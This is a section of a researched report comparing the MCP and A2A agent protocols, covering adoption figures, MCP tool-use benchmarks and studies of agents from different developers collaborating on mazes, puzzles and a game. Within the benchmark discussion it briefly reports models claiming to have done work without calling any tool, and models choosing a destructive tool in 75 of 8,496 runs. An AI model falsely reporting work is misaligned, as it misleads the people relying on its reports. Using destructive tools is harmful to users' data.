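Google usually replies that an agent is not a tool. Google's *エージェント間(A2A)プロトコルのスタートガイド*, a tutorial in Japanese, explains that A2A lets agents deal with each other as agents or as users, for example when one places an order with another. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), Scott Gerlach of the security company StackHawk compares using MCP and A2A to renovating a bathroom. A plumber uses MCP for the tools he needs to move the sink, but he needs A2A to call in the people who repair and paint the wall.

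The comparison describes a division of labour but does not show that it needs two protocols, because the plumber could also call the painter through MCP. A better argument for A2A is that it already standardises refusals, questions between agents and follow-up requests, most of which the designer of an MCP tool has to invent. If 20 shipping firms each invent their own version, the purchasing agent has to handle 20 designs. A2A is therefore most likely to be worth the extra software when the manufacturer deals with many firms.

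Developers don't have to choose permanently between A2A and MCP. According to Smith's *One Agent, Every Channel* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Framework can now offer the same agent over both protocols. Google also mentions that an application can combine them by listing A2A agents as MCP resources and then communicating with those agents through A2A.

### Who actually uses them

A protocol is useful only if the other company supports it too, so adoption may matter more than any benchmark. Published adoption figures measure different things, and people often confuse them.

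Endorsements are the easiest to count. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in April 2026, up from just over 50 a year earlier. The announcement also mentions production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations, but does not name or count any deployments. The blog post *The agent stack just became a standard* turned the figure into the much stronger claim that 150 organisations were "running it in production".

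Support from cloud platforms is more concrete. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all built A2A into services that companies use to run agents, so many developers can use it without installing much. But customers of those services may never turn it on.

Download counts suggest that MCP is far ahead of A2A. In the 30 days to 9 August 2026, MCP's Python package had about 328 million downloads and A2A's had about 14 million, according to the personal site veda.ng. For JavaScript, the site counted 198 million downloads of MCP's package and 803 downloads of A2A's, but it warns that the package it checked may miss many A2A installations. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, because a company's test system may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and a framework may install A2A for developers who never call another agent.

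The best usage figure is for MCP. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls more than doubled in August 2026 and reached 98 times their January level. The foundation, which hosts MCP, doesn't give the January number, so the growth could have started from a small base. It also reports that one company, Resend, passed a million calls in a month. The Linux Foundation's announcement has no comparable count of A2A tasks.

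Companies can endorse a protocol long before many sites use it. Shopify, Walmart, Visa and Stripe backed the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard, when Google launched it in January 2026. Four months later, a scan of more than 3 million websites found it on 26 of them, PPC Land reported. The scarcity of Agent Cards on the public web is weaker evidence that A2A is little used, because a shopping protocol has to be visible to the public, while an agent that gives freight quotes to existing customers doesn't. Many A2A agents may run inside company networks or behind logins, where a scan of the public web wouldn't find them.

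## How well do agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol?

On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark maintained by the data company Scale AI, the best models now complete about 88% of the problems. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on a different set of problems, and the best model solved 51%. Both benchmarks use MCP servers and require several steps of work. But they cover different models, offer different tools and define success differently, so neither figure means much without an explanation of how the test works.

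### Choices in designing a benchmark

A benchmark task is one test problem, such as "find a rate for 12 tonnes of castings from Rotterdam to Chicago and add it to the shipping calendar". The model gets the request and a set of tools to call, and software scores the outcome.

Live servers make a test realistic, with real delays and error messages, but their data change. If a rate was $4,180 when the designers recorded the answer and is $4,350 during the test, a model that correctly reports the current rate will be marked wrong. Scale AI avoids this by running real servers in its own containers, filling their databases and files with fixed data, and choosing questions whose answers should stay the same.

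Other benchmarks simulate the servers. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for apps that need a personal account, such as Slack and Instagram. The researchers called the real servers with valid and deliberately faulty inputs, recorded the replies, and had a language model write Python programs that imitate the servers. Every model is then tested under the same conditions, but the recorded calls limit how accurate the imitation can be.

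Benchmark designers also decide whether to give the agent the right tools or make it find them. Most supply them, mixed with distractors, which are similar tools the agent doesn't need. MCP-Atlas offers 10 to 25 tools per task.

Software can score an agent by comparing its final answer with a reference answer, but the reference becomes outdated when the data change. It can also check whether the agent called the expected tools, but that penalises an agent that got the same freight rate from a different tool. Effect-based scoring checks what the calls achieved. For the freight request, it would check that a rate for the right route and weight came back and that the calendar has a new entry, whichever tools the agent used.

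Two benchmarks from 2025, MCP-Bench and MCPMark, moved testing towards longer tasks that combine several tools (He, Chen and colleagues, *From Language to Action*, 2026). MCP-Bench had 250 tools and used a language model as the judge. A newer benchmark, *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses the same grading method, and the leading models of early 2026 scored a little over 7 out of 10 on it. On MCP-Universe, also from 2025, frontier models completed only 43.7% of 231 tasks (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, 2026). MCP-Atlas is a better guide to current performance because Scale AI keeps adding new models to it.

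### Frontier models on MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 human-written tasks that cover 36 servers and 220 tools. The requests don't name the tools, and each takes three to six calls. In about a third of the tasks, a later step depends on the result of an earlier one.

In one task, the agent must find the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, and the date and region of the user's most engaging ad campaign between 2015 and 2023. The reference answer consists of five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the fact that three campaigns tie for first place, their dates and their regions. A language model judges each claim as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0), and the agent passes if the average is at least 75%. GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaigns, so it scored 40% and failed. GPT-5 found everything, including the tie.

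That threshold is too low for some kinds of work. Suppose a correct freight quote had four claims: the route, the weight, the price and whether the price includes the fuel surcharge. An agent that got only the price wrong would score exactly 75% and pass.

These are the highest scores on Scale AI's leaderboard, with one model from each developer:

| Model | Developer | Benchmark tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
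| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 88.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 87.2% |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 84.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 81.8% |

Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the first two models are effectively tied. The list does not yet include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

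Scores from before April 2026 aren't comparable with these. That month, Scale AI upgraded the judge, added retries for calls that fail because of temporary technical faults, replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls, and rescored every model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 54.1% to 70.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 62.3% to 69.8%, so Opus lost its eight-point lead although neither model had changed. (The new entry for Opus specifies a high effort setting, which may explain part of its rise.) The new top score is 26 points higher than the old one, but the improvement under the same rules is about 18 points.

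Scale AI keeps half of the benchmark tasks private so that developers can't train on them. GPT-5.5 passed 79.4% of the public half and 75.3% overall, which implies 71.2% on the private half. This gap is probably due to the public tasks being easier, rather than to GPT-5.5 having trained on them, because o3-pro, which OpenAI released before the public half came out, has a similar gap (48.8% on the public half and 40.2% on the private half).

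### Turning a recorded success into a test

Kamiński and colleagues wanted a benchmark that developers could rerun on their own servers, so software does almost all of the work:

1. A language model reads the definitions of the available tools and proposes a realistic goal.
2. An explorer agent pursues the goal on live servers, while software records every call and reply.
3. If the explorer succeeds, another model, the distiller, writes a request without tool names and a list of checkpoints that a solution has to meet.
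4. Software scores the recording against its own checkpoints, and discards the benchmark task if the recording doesn't meet them.

In one recording, the explorer compared Apple, Microsoft and Google. It fetched current information about their shares, along with quarterly earnings, a year of prices and two kinds of financial statement. The distiller turned these calls into five checkpoints about their effects. The explorer got the prices with the `download` tool, but the price checkpoint also accepts `get_price_history` because both tools return the same data. About 15.5% of such checkpoints in the full collection accept more than one tool.

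A benchmark task can also list forbidden effects, such as deleting the wrong file, and an agent that causes any of them fails the task. The order of the steps matters only if one step depends on the result of another.

The sixth checkpoint in the share comparison requires the final message to contain six words or phrases, among them "fundamentals" and "balance sheet". An agent could do all the work correctly and fail because it wrote "finances" instead. This check comes close to grading the final answer, which Kamiński and colleagues write that they never do.

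### Why a valid new route fails

The tested models receive recorded replies instead of using the live servers. When a model makes a call, software looks for a similar call in the recording and returns its reply, a technique known as replay. Without replay, a model's score would depend on the day of the test. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recordings on the live servers, 938 calls completed, and only 33% of them returned the same result as before. Nearly all the others worked but returned different data. Results were identical for 90% of calls to developer tools and 19% of calls to science and health servers.

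Replay can return only the replies recorded from the explorer's calls. For example, the explorer might have got the Rotterdam rate from the shipping firm's rate server, while a tested model requests the same rate from a port operator's tariff server. The model's call would work on live servers, but replay has no recorded reply for it, so the model gets an error and the checkpoint stays unmet.

This restriction seems to affect even the tools that a checkpoint lists as alternatives. In the share comparison, the explorer called `download` but never `get_price_history`. A model that called `get_price_history` would meet the checkpoint in principle, but replay would have no price history to return. The benchmark has a live mode without this restriction, but Kamiński and colleagues didn't use it for the main results.

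### How 24 models did

The full collection has 1,845 benchmark tasks on 121 servers. The main test used 750 of these tasks, 50 from each of 15 categories. Each model got the tools it needed plus eight distractors, and made three attempts at each task. The score, pass^3, counts a task as solved only if all three attempts succeed.

| Model | Average single attempt | pass^3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 51.2% |
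| GLM-5.1 | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.3% | 42.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 41.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.4% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 38.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 25.7% |

The other 13 were small models that the researchers ran on their own hardware: Granite 3B, Gemma 4 E4B and E2B, Qwen3-8B, Nemotron Nano 4B, Qwen2.5 in two sizes, xLAM-2 8B, ToolACE-2 8B, Hermes 3 8B, Ministral 3 3B, Hammer 2.1 7B and SmolLM3 3B. Their scores ranged from 22.5% down to 7.2%.

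This test includes only smaller models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so 51% is not the limit of what current agents can do. Its ranking also differs from that of MCP-Atlas, where GPT-5.4 mini beats Claude Haiku 4.5 by 56.7% to 40.2%. Here GPT-5.4 mini loses by 25.7% to 41.1%. Some of this difference may come from the effort setting, which was at its highest for GPT-5.4 mini on MCP-Atlas. Still, a developer who used only one leaderboard to choose between these two models could easily pick the wrong one.

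Of the benchmark tasks, 31% were solved by none of the 24 models, and 2% were solved by all of them. The average success rate fell from 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools to 23% for three or four tools and 13% for five or more. These averages include 14 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so a strong model will do better at every chain length.

Models rarely confused look-alike tools, calling the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs. Kamiński and colleagues had predicted that carefully chosen look-alikes would raise this rate by at least 15 percentage points compared with random distractors, but the increase was 0.6 points. When a destructive tool was available alongside the right one, models used the destructive one in 75 of 8,496 runs.

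### What three attempts reveal

If every attempt at every benchmark task succeeded with the same probability p, and the attempts were independent, the chance that k attempts all succeed would be:

pass^k = p^k

GLM-5.1 succeeded in 58% of single attempts and had a pass^3 of 50.3%. If its attempts at a task were independent, its pass^3 would have been about 20% (0.58³ ≈ 0.195). The three strongest models on the list lost only 7 to 8 points between the single attempt and pass^3, whereas independent attempts would have meant a loss of nearly 40.

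The assumption that fails is that all benchmark tasks are equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that GLM-5.1 always solved 48% of them, solved another 20% half the time, and never solved the remaining 32%. Then the two scores would be:

- Single attempt: 48% + (0.5 × 20%) = 58%
- pass^3: 48% + (0.125 × 20%) = 50.5%

This mixture almost exactly matches the measured results. Other mixtures would fit too, but they all include a large group of benchmark tasks that the model nearly always solves and another that it nearly always fails.

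If the shipping firm's agent fails on the same kinds of request each time, such as those with two ports in one country, the firm can identify those kinds in testing and send such requests to a person. But running a failed request again will rarely help. Attempts may also vary more in real use than in this test, because replay removes outages and changing data. Even in this test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K2.6 were less consistent than other models, and each lost about 11 points.

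### How many of the failures are real?

A faulty benchmark task also fails every time, so it adds to the same pattern. People reviewed all 750 results of Qwen3.6-35B, some of them more than once, which gave 975 verdicts to compare with the software's:

| | Person would pass it | Person would fail it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software passed it | 488 | 26 |
| Software failed it | 230 | 231 |

People agreed with 95% of the software's passes but only half of its failures. By their verdicts, the model succeeded 74% of the time instead of 53%. Kamiński and colleagues call the scoring deliberately strict and describe the scores as lower bounds. That is fair, but the bound is loose for this model, at 21 points too low. They reviewed only one model, so nobody knows whether the strictness also changes how models rank.

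They also found that in 104 of the 750 benchmark tasks, the explorer's own recording didn't meet all the checkpoints. These had been distilled before the check in step 4 existed. The share of tasks that none of the 24 models solved was 4.3 times as high among these faulty tasks as among the others. If 31% of the 750 went unsolved, that ratio implies roughly 95 of the 233 or so unsolved tasks were faulty. Excluding the faulty tasks raises every model's score by about six points and doesn't change the ranking.

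Two smaller problems remain. The language models that wrote the benchmark tasks came from some of the same families as the models under test. On average this made almost no difference, but GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on tasks written by its own family and 46.4% on the rest. Without its own family's tasks, it drops from second place to third. The scoring also makes no allowance for sensible questions. An agent could fail for asking which kind of ton the customer means, even though that is the right thing to do for a freight quote.

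### Finding the tool first

In the main test, the right tools were always on the list. Kamiński and colleagues also tried four of the models on 150 benchmark tasks with the tools hidden in a catalogue of 1,168. A retriever, a program that compares the wording of the request with each tool's name and description, picked the closest matches and gave only those to the model. The table has the success rates for single attempts:

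| Tools offered | Share of benchmark tasks with every needed tool available | Claude Haiku | Kimi | MiniMax | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designers' short list | 100% | 37.3% | 42.7% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| 4 retrieved | 36.7% | 16.7% | 21.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| 8 retrieved | 48.0% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% |
| 16 retrieved | 62.7% | 24.0% | 33.3% | 31.3% | 38.0% |
| 32 retrieved | 75.3% | 28.7% | 34.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
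| Whole catalogue | 100% | Not run | Not run | 36.0% | Not run |

With eight retrieved tools, the models lost between 16 and 23 points. Most of the loss came from the retriever, which left out a necessary tool in more than half of the benchmark tasks. Of 1,905 attempts without a necessary tool, only one succeeded. Qwen, the strongest of the four models, lost the most because its greater skill didn't help when a necessary tool was missing.

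MiniMax-M3's results separate the effect of a missing tool from the effect of clutter. Compared with the short list, the model lost 8 points when given all 1,168 definitions and 20 points when given eight retrieved tools. So it is safer to give a model too many tools than to risk leaving out the right one, although including the whole catalogue made each request 10 to 30 times longer and therefore more expensive. The retriever chose tools only once, based on the customer's wording, so an agent that could search again after a poor first result might lose fewer points.

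A server that closely matches the wording of a request may still not work. He et al., who collected 5,642 MCP servers to study how to recommend them, point out that a server can fit the request but need a different programming language or operating environment.

### Tools that change between versions

A server's developer can rename a tool, add inputs or rewrite a description at any time. Liu and colleagues tracked 515 servers across 9,273 published versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. They also tested remote servers every week for three months, and the share that responded fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

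To measure what such changes do to agents, they took 123 servers with 1,272 tools and wrote 201 benchmark tasks for them. Old versions of servers often no longer run, so the researchers made new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 edited the servers' code, making one of 11 kinds of change in each round, and another model tested whether the edited tools still worked. Twelve models then attempted the benchmark tasks on the original servers, after three rounds of changes and after five. A language model graded how well each one fulfilled the request, on a scale of 1 to 10:

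| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

One request was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. On the original server, the agent searched by city and found every train. The new description of the ticket tool mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between only two stations and missed the other trains. Its grade fell from a perfect score to 5, although both versions of the tool worked and the new description was accurate. A freight server could cause the same mistake by mentioning terminal codes, if the agent then checked prices for only one of Rotterdam's terminals.

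Adding a tool lowered the grade by 0.96 points on average, and rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 0.81. Removing tools or inputs made little difference. This fits the catalogue test, where clutter also hurt performance.

In the main test, each agent read the current tool definitions from scratch and had no memory of the earlier version, so it had no change to adapt to. Liu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as a weakness in how agents adapt to change. The edited servers may instead have been harder to use, or the tasks may have suited the original servers, since the researchers had written them for those servers and checked there that an agent could do them.

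A second experiment points towards the latter explanation. For 50 servers, the researchers found real older versions that still ran. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones, and both Claude models also did worse on the older ones. If servers became harder as they evolved, the older versions should have been easier. A request written for one version probably works less well on any other. This is still a problem for a shipping firm that wrote its agent's instructions last year, so the firm has good reason to repeat its tests whenever a server changes.

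### One big tool or many small ones

The shipping firm could offer its database as ten small tools or as a single large one. Paschalides and colleagues tested this choice with 81 scenarios from nine fields, such as smart homes, warehouses and healthcare. They built simulated servers with four different sets of tools on top of the same data and functions. Nine models, all small enough to run on a local machine, attempted every scenario three times with each set, which made 8,748 runs. The freight tools in this table are only an illustration:

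| Tools | Freight equivalent | Scenarios completed | Inputs correct | Runs with no tool call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 to 10, one per operation | `get_base_rate`, `get_surcharge`, `get_port_fee` and so on | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4, one per kind of job | `check_status`, `book`, `configure`, `analyse_costs` | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2, for reading and writing | `freight_query`, `freight_control` | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
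| 1 for everything | `freight`, with an `action` input | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models did best with four tools. Paschalides and colleagues report relative gains of 16.4% over the smallest tools and 33.6% over the single tool, or about 7 and 13 percentage points.

When a model has many small tools, it has to pick the right ones and call them in the right order. A single tool removes the need to pick, but the model has to put everything into the tool's inputs, including which operation to run. In more than a quarter of runs with the single tool, the model answered without calling it, sometimes claiming to have done the work.

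The tool sets also differ in how many calls a task needs, which makes the cause harder to identify. In one smart-home scenario, the agent has to lock the doors, turn on the cameras and set an alarm rule for the night. This takes eight calls with the small tools, three with the set of four, and five with either of the larger designs. So the set of four may have done well partly because it needed fewer calls.

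The paper also concludes that interface design can matter more than model size, because Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters and the best set of tools, beat GPT-OSS, with 20.9 billion parameters and a worse set. But Llama also won by 61% to 44% when both models had the best set, so the comparison mostly shows that Llama was better at these scenarios. How a developer divides up the tools may affect large models much less, as Paschalides and colleagues also suspect, but they didn't test any large models.

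### Model, interface, benchmark or protocol?

Some failures clearly come from the model. More than half of GPT-OSS's runs in the smart-home and warehouse scenarios ended in an error, mostly because its calls broke the required format. Llama 3.2 had no such errors with the same servers. Models also often stop early. In Scale AI's analysis of failures on MCP-Atlas, the model had called no tool at all in 36% of them and had finished only part of the work in 26%. That analysis seems to date from when Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first, so the shares may be different for today's best models.

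It is harder to tell whether the model or the server's developer is responsible for wrong inputs, which made up 14% of failures on MCP-Atlas and 18% of unmet checkpoints in DynamicMCPBench. A model can misread a clear description, but flawed descriptions are common. The same models also filled in twice as many inputs correctly when Paschalides and colleagues gave them four tools instead of ten, so the server's developer shares the responsibility.

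In DynamicMCPBench, the largest group of unmet checkpoints (49%) is values or evidence that the agent didn't produce. Kamiński and colleagues interpret this mainly as a sign that agents stop before gathering everything. But some of these failures must come from the scoring, because a correct final message that lacks the expected words is counted in the same group.

These experiments reveal little about MCP itself, because the models reached their tools through MCP in all of them. Paschalides and colleagues cite a 2025 study, MCPGAUGE, which found that adding MCP tools doesn't always improve a model's results, but that finding is about the effect of having tools. To test the protocol, researchers would have to give a model the same tools with the same descriptions, once through MCP and once through ordinary function calling. The results may well be the same, since the host puts the same definitions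 into the model's context either way. The experiments also score only tool calls, so they don't cover newer parts of MCP such as questions to the user and jobs that take hours.

The shipping firm can still find the source of its own failures by changing one thing at a time. If its agent keeps misquoting a route, the firm can repeat the request with another model, and then with the original model and a rewritten tool description. If neither helps, the firm should check whether the expected price in the test is correct.

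## How well do agents from different developers work together?

Two agents usually do worse together than one agent that has all the information, even when both run the same model. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show no consistent further drop in performance when the two models come from different developers. Each agent's capability seems to matter more.

People easily confuse three kinds of test. Some use A2A only to deliver test questions to an agent. Others have copies of one model cooperate, which shows whether the model can share work but not whether it can work with another developer's model. Only the third kind, which combines models from different developers, resembles the freight example, where neither company chooses the other's model.

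### Exams that run over A2A

Most benchmarks come with their own test program, so an agent's developer has to write new integration code for each one. AgentBeats, a platform for evaluating agents, turns the benchmark into an agent, called the assessor, that sends out the problems, collects the answers and computes the scores. The assessor communicates with the tested agent over A2A, and both use tools through MCP. An agent tested on 20 benchmarks would therefore need one integration instead of 20, which *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) presents as the main benefit. *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds that benchmark-specific test programs differ too much from the conditions in which agents work.

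AgentBeats also ran a competition. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), participants in the second phase built agents to take on the best assessors from the first. One assessor that won a prize tests code for PETSc, a library of more than 6,000 functions for scientific computing. Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, describe how it works:

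1. The assessor creates an A2A task that describes a problem in ordinary language.
2. The tested agent returns source files as artifacts, with details of how to run them.
3. The assessor calls two MCP tools, `compile` and `run`, which build the program and run it in a sandbox.
4. The program gets zero if it doesn't compile, crashes, mishandles memory or breaks PETSc's basic rules of use. Otherwise, ten further checks score its accuracy, speed and quality. Six of them use a language model.

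The tested models wrote readable code but struggled to solve the harder problems correctly and to follow PETSc's conventions. For example, they often used an error-handling command that PETSc deprecated in 2022. The programs still gave the right answer, so an ordinary pass-or-fail test would have missed this.

The assessor and the tested agent can come from different developers and run on different machines, and neither needs access to the other's internals. This is good evidence that A2A can connect agents built separately, but the two agents aren't cooperating, because one is only testing the other. A manufacturer would do the same if it asked five shipping agents for a price it already knew, to see which of them got it right.

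### Half a maze each

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which two agents have to cooperate to solve a maze. Each agent gets a map of the same six-by-six grid with about half the cells hidden, but the two maps combined show the whole maze. The agents have to agree on every move, and they have up to 50 turns to reach the goal. They write in ordinary language and can describe the maze however they like. A third model then extracts the agreed route from the conversation, and software checks it against the real maze.

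The main score gives partial credit:

score = (a − b) / a

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance left to the goal when the agents stop. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the agents stop 2 steps short of the goal, they score (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75.

The researchers tested 32 models. With the whole map, about half of them solved nearly every maze alone. When one model got both half-maps, about a third of the models did significantly worse. When two copies of a model got one half-map each, almost all did. These are some of the results for two copies:

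| Model | Mazes solved | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Grok 4 | 84% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 0.85 |
| o3 | 66% | 0.88 |
| Grok 3 | 13% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 nano | 5% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% | 0.39 |

GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies working together almost never reached the goal. GPT-5 did almost as well in a pair as alone. Its few failures occurred because the grading software misread its notation, and it did nearly as well on 10×10 grids. The models tested are at least a year old, so current ones may well find such small mazes easy.

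The instructions may have widened the gap by telling agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry. Agents working alone got the same instruction, but haste probably hurts a pair more, because the two agents have to use some of their messages to agree on what their words mean.

### How two agents misread one grid

In one exchange between two copies of Grok 3, the start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5). The confusion involved two other cells:

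| Cell | First agent's map | Second agent's map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1, column 2 | Path | Hidden |
| Row 2, column 1 | Hidden | Wall |

The first agent wrote its coordinates as (row, column) without saying so. It correctly reported that (1, 2) was a path. The second agent read the coordinates as (column, row), so it looked at row 2, column 1, where its own map had a wall. The start and the goal didn't expose the mix-up, because (1, 1) and (5, 5) are the same cells in either order. The first agent also made a mistake by reporting (2, 1) as a path when its map didn't show that cell.

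A2A would not have prevented this, because `{"cell": [1, 2]}` is valid JSON whichever number is the row. A schema with separate `row` and `column` fields would have helped, but someone has to think of that in advance, and the agents could still count the rows from opposite ends.

Dates cause the same trouble in freight. If an American purchasing agent writes 03/04 for 4 March, a Dutch shipping agent will probably read it as 3 April. Testing the connection with 05/05 won't reveal the problem, because both agents will read it as 5 May.

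### Partners from another developer

Davidson and colleagues also combined models from four developers. The table shows the share of mazes that each pair solved:

| Model that starts | With Grok 3 mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 78% | 82% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 64% | 75% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 54% | 23% | 25% |
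| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 42% | 33% | 23% |

The four same-model pairs solved 48% of mazes on average, and the twelve mixed pairs solved 57.5%. Each model makes up the same share of both groups, so the comparison is fair, and mixing developers didn't lower the success rate. Claude Sonnet 4 skews the comparison a little because two copies of it sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the last move, or split up to explore separately, which the grading software couldn't handle. Without Sonnet, the averages are 56% for same-model pairs and 61% for mixed pairs.

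GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest models, are missing from this comparison because the published results pair each of them only with models from its own developer.

The researchers also suggest that models work somewhat better with others from the same developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weak model, did much better with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with GPT-4.1. But Flash was also much better at these mazes than GPT-4.1, which could explain the difference.

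Pairs of different models disagreed more than pairs of the same model, for which the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower. But disagreement isn't always bad. In one conversation, Grok 3 mini proposed a correct move and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected. Grok compared their maps again, Gemini corrected its mistake, and they continued.

### Who speaks first

The order of speaking had a large effect in the mazes:

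| Pair (stronger model first) | Solved when the stronger model starts | Solved when the weaker model starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 31% |
| Grok 3 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 57% |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 69% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 54% |

The opening messages may explain this. When o3 started the conversation, it defined a coordinate system, stated where it was and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini started, it explained only what the map's symbols meant, and o3 partly copied its style and planned just a few steps ahead.

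This led to a remedy called relay inference, in which a strong model writes the first message and a weaker one then takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved results for both weak models in the test. The message couldn't have contained the solution, since o3 had seen only half the maze. Bringing in o3 partway through a conversation between two weak models helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer the two had already talked.

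Under A2A, the client agent always sends the first message, so when a purchasing agent contacts a shipping firm's agent, the purchasing agent decides how to frame the request, even if it runs the weaker model. The shipping firm can partly make up for this in its Agent Card, which the purchasing agent reads beforehand. For example, the firm could state in the skill's description that weights are in kilograms and include a weight in kilograms in the example request.

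### Where conversations go wrong

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle, again giving each agent half the information. The weakest models' success rate fell by about half when they worked with a copy of themselves instead of alone. Every model's success rate fell most on spatial puzzles and least on puzzles whose answer must satisfy several constraints.

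The researchers traced the failures to four habits. In the freight example, they would look like this:

- Unfounded claims: the purchasing agent gives a weight for the crates that appears nowhere in its order.
- Missing questions: the shipping agent doesn't ask what the crates weigh.
- No combining: the shipping agent names a price before it has put the weight, route and rate together.
- No recalculation: the purchasing agent accepts the total without checking it.

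Most failed conversations had at least two of these habits. The researchers then added an instruction against each habit to the agents' prompts, which closed 38% of the gap on average, give or take 14 points. A developer can easily try this today. However, both agents got the instructions in the test, whereas the manufacturer can change only its own agent's prompt.

Sun and colleagues also tested three mixed pairs, all with GPT-4.1 nano as the weak partner. Two copies of nano averaged 0.35 out of 1, and two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87. Sonnet and nano together scored 0.73, well above the 0.61 midpoint between those averages. Nano's pairing with GPT-5, which has the same developer, did about as well (0.71 to 0.76) as its pairings with Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.72 to 0.73). These results show no obvious effect of sharing a developer, though three pairs are too few to rule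 one out.

Speaking order hardly mattered here, though GPT-5 and nano did slightly better when nano started. So the advantage of a strong opening may depend on the kind of problem.

### Teams of three

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three agents, a warrior, a forager and a miner, in a survival game. Some jobs require several agents to act in the same step, and others require one agent to finish what another has just started. The game scores this coordination separately from ordinary progress. Coordination was hard for every model. The best team, three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 17.5% of the available coordination reward at the hardest setting, and only 5.3% when its members couldn't send messages.

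The researchers compared each mixed team with the average of its three models when each played with copies of itself:

| Team | Change in coordination (points) | Change in ordinary progress (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three sizes of Gemma 4 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Gemma | −2.9 | +2.0 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Qwen | −2.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma, Qwen | −3.0 | +1.8 |
| Gemini and two Gemmas | −6.9 | −0.1 |
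| The same three, with other roles | −3.3 | +1.0 |

All six teams coordinated worse than their baseline. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have trouble aligning how they communicate and plan. But Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, so only three teams mixed developers. Those three lost 2.7 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the three all-Google teams.

The loss may not need any incompatibility to explain it. Suppose a job succeeds only if all three agents do their part, which a strong agent does 90% of the time and a weak one 30%:

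- Three strong agents: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%
- Three weak agents: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 3%
- One strong and two weak agents: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 8%

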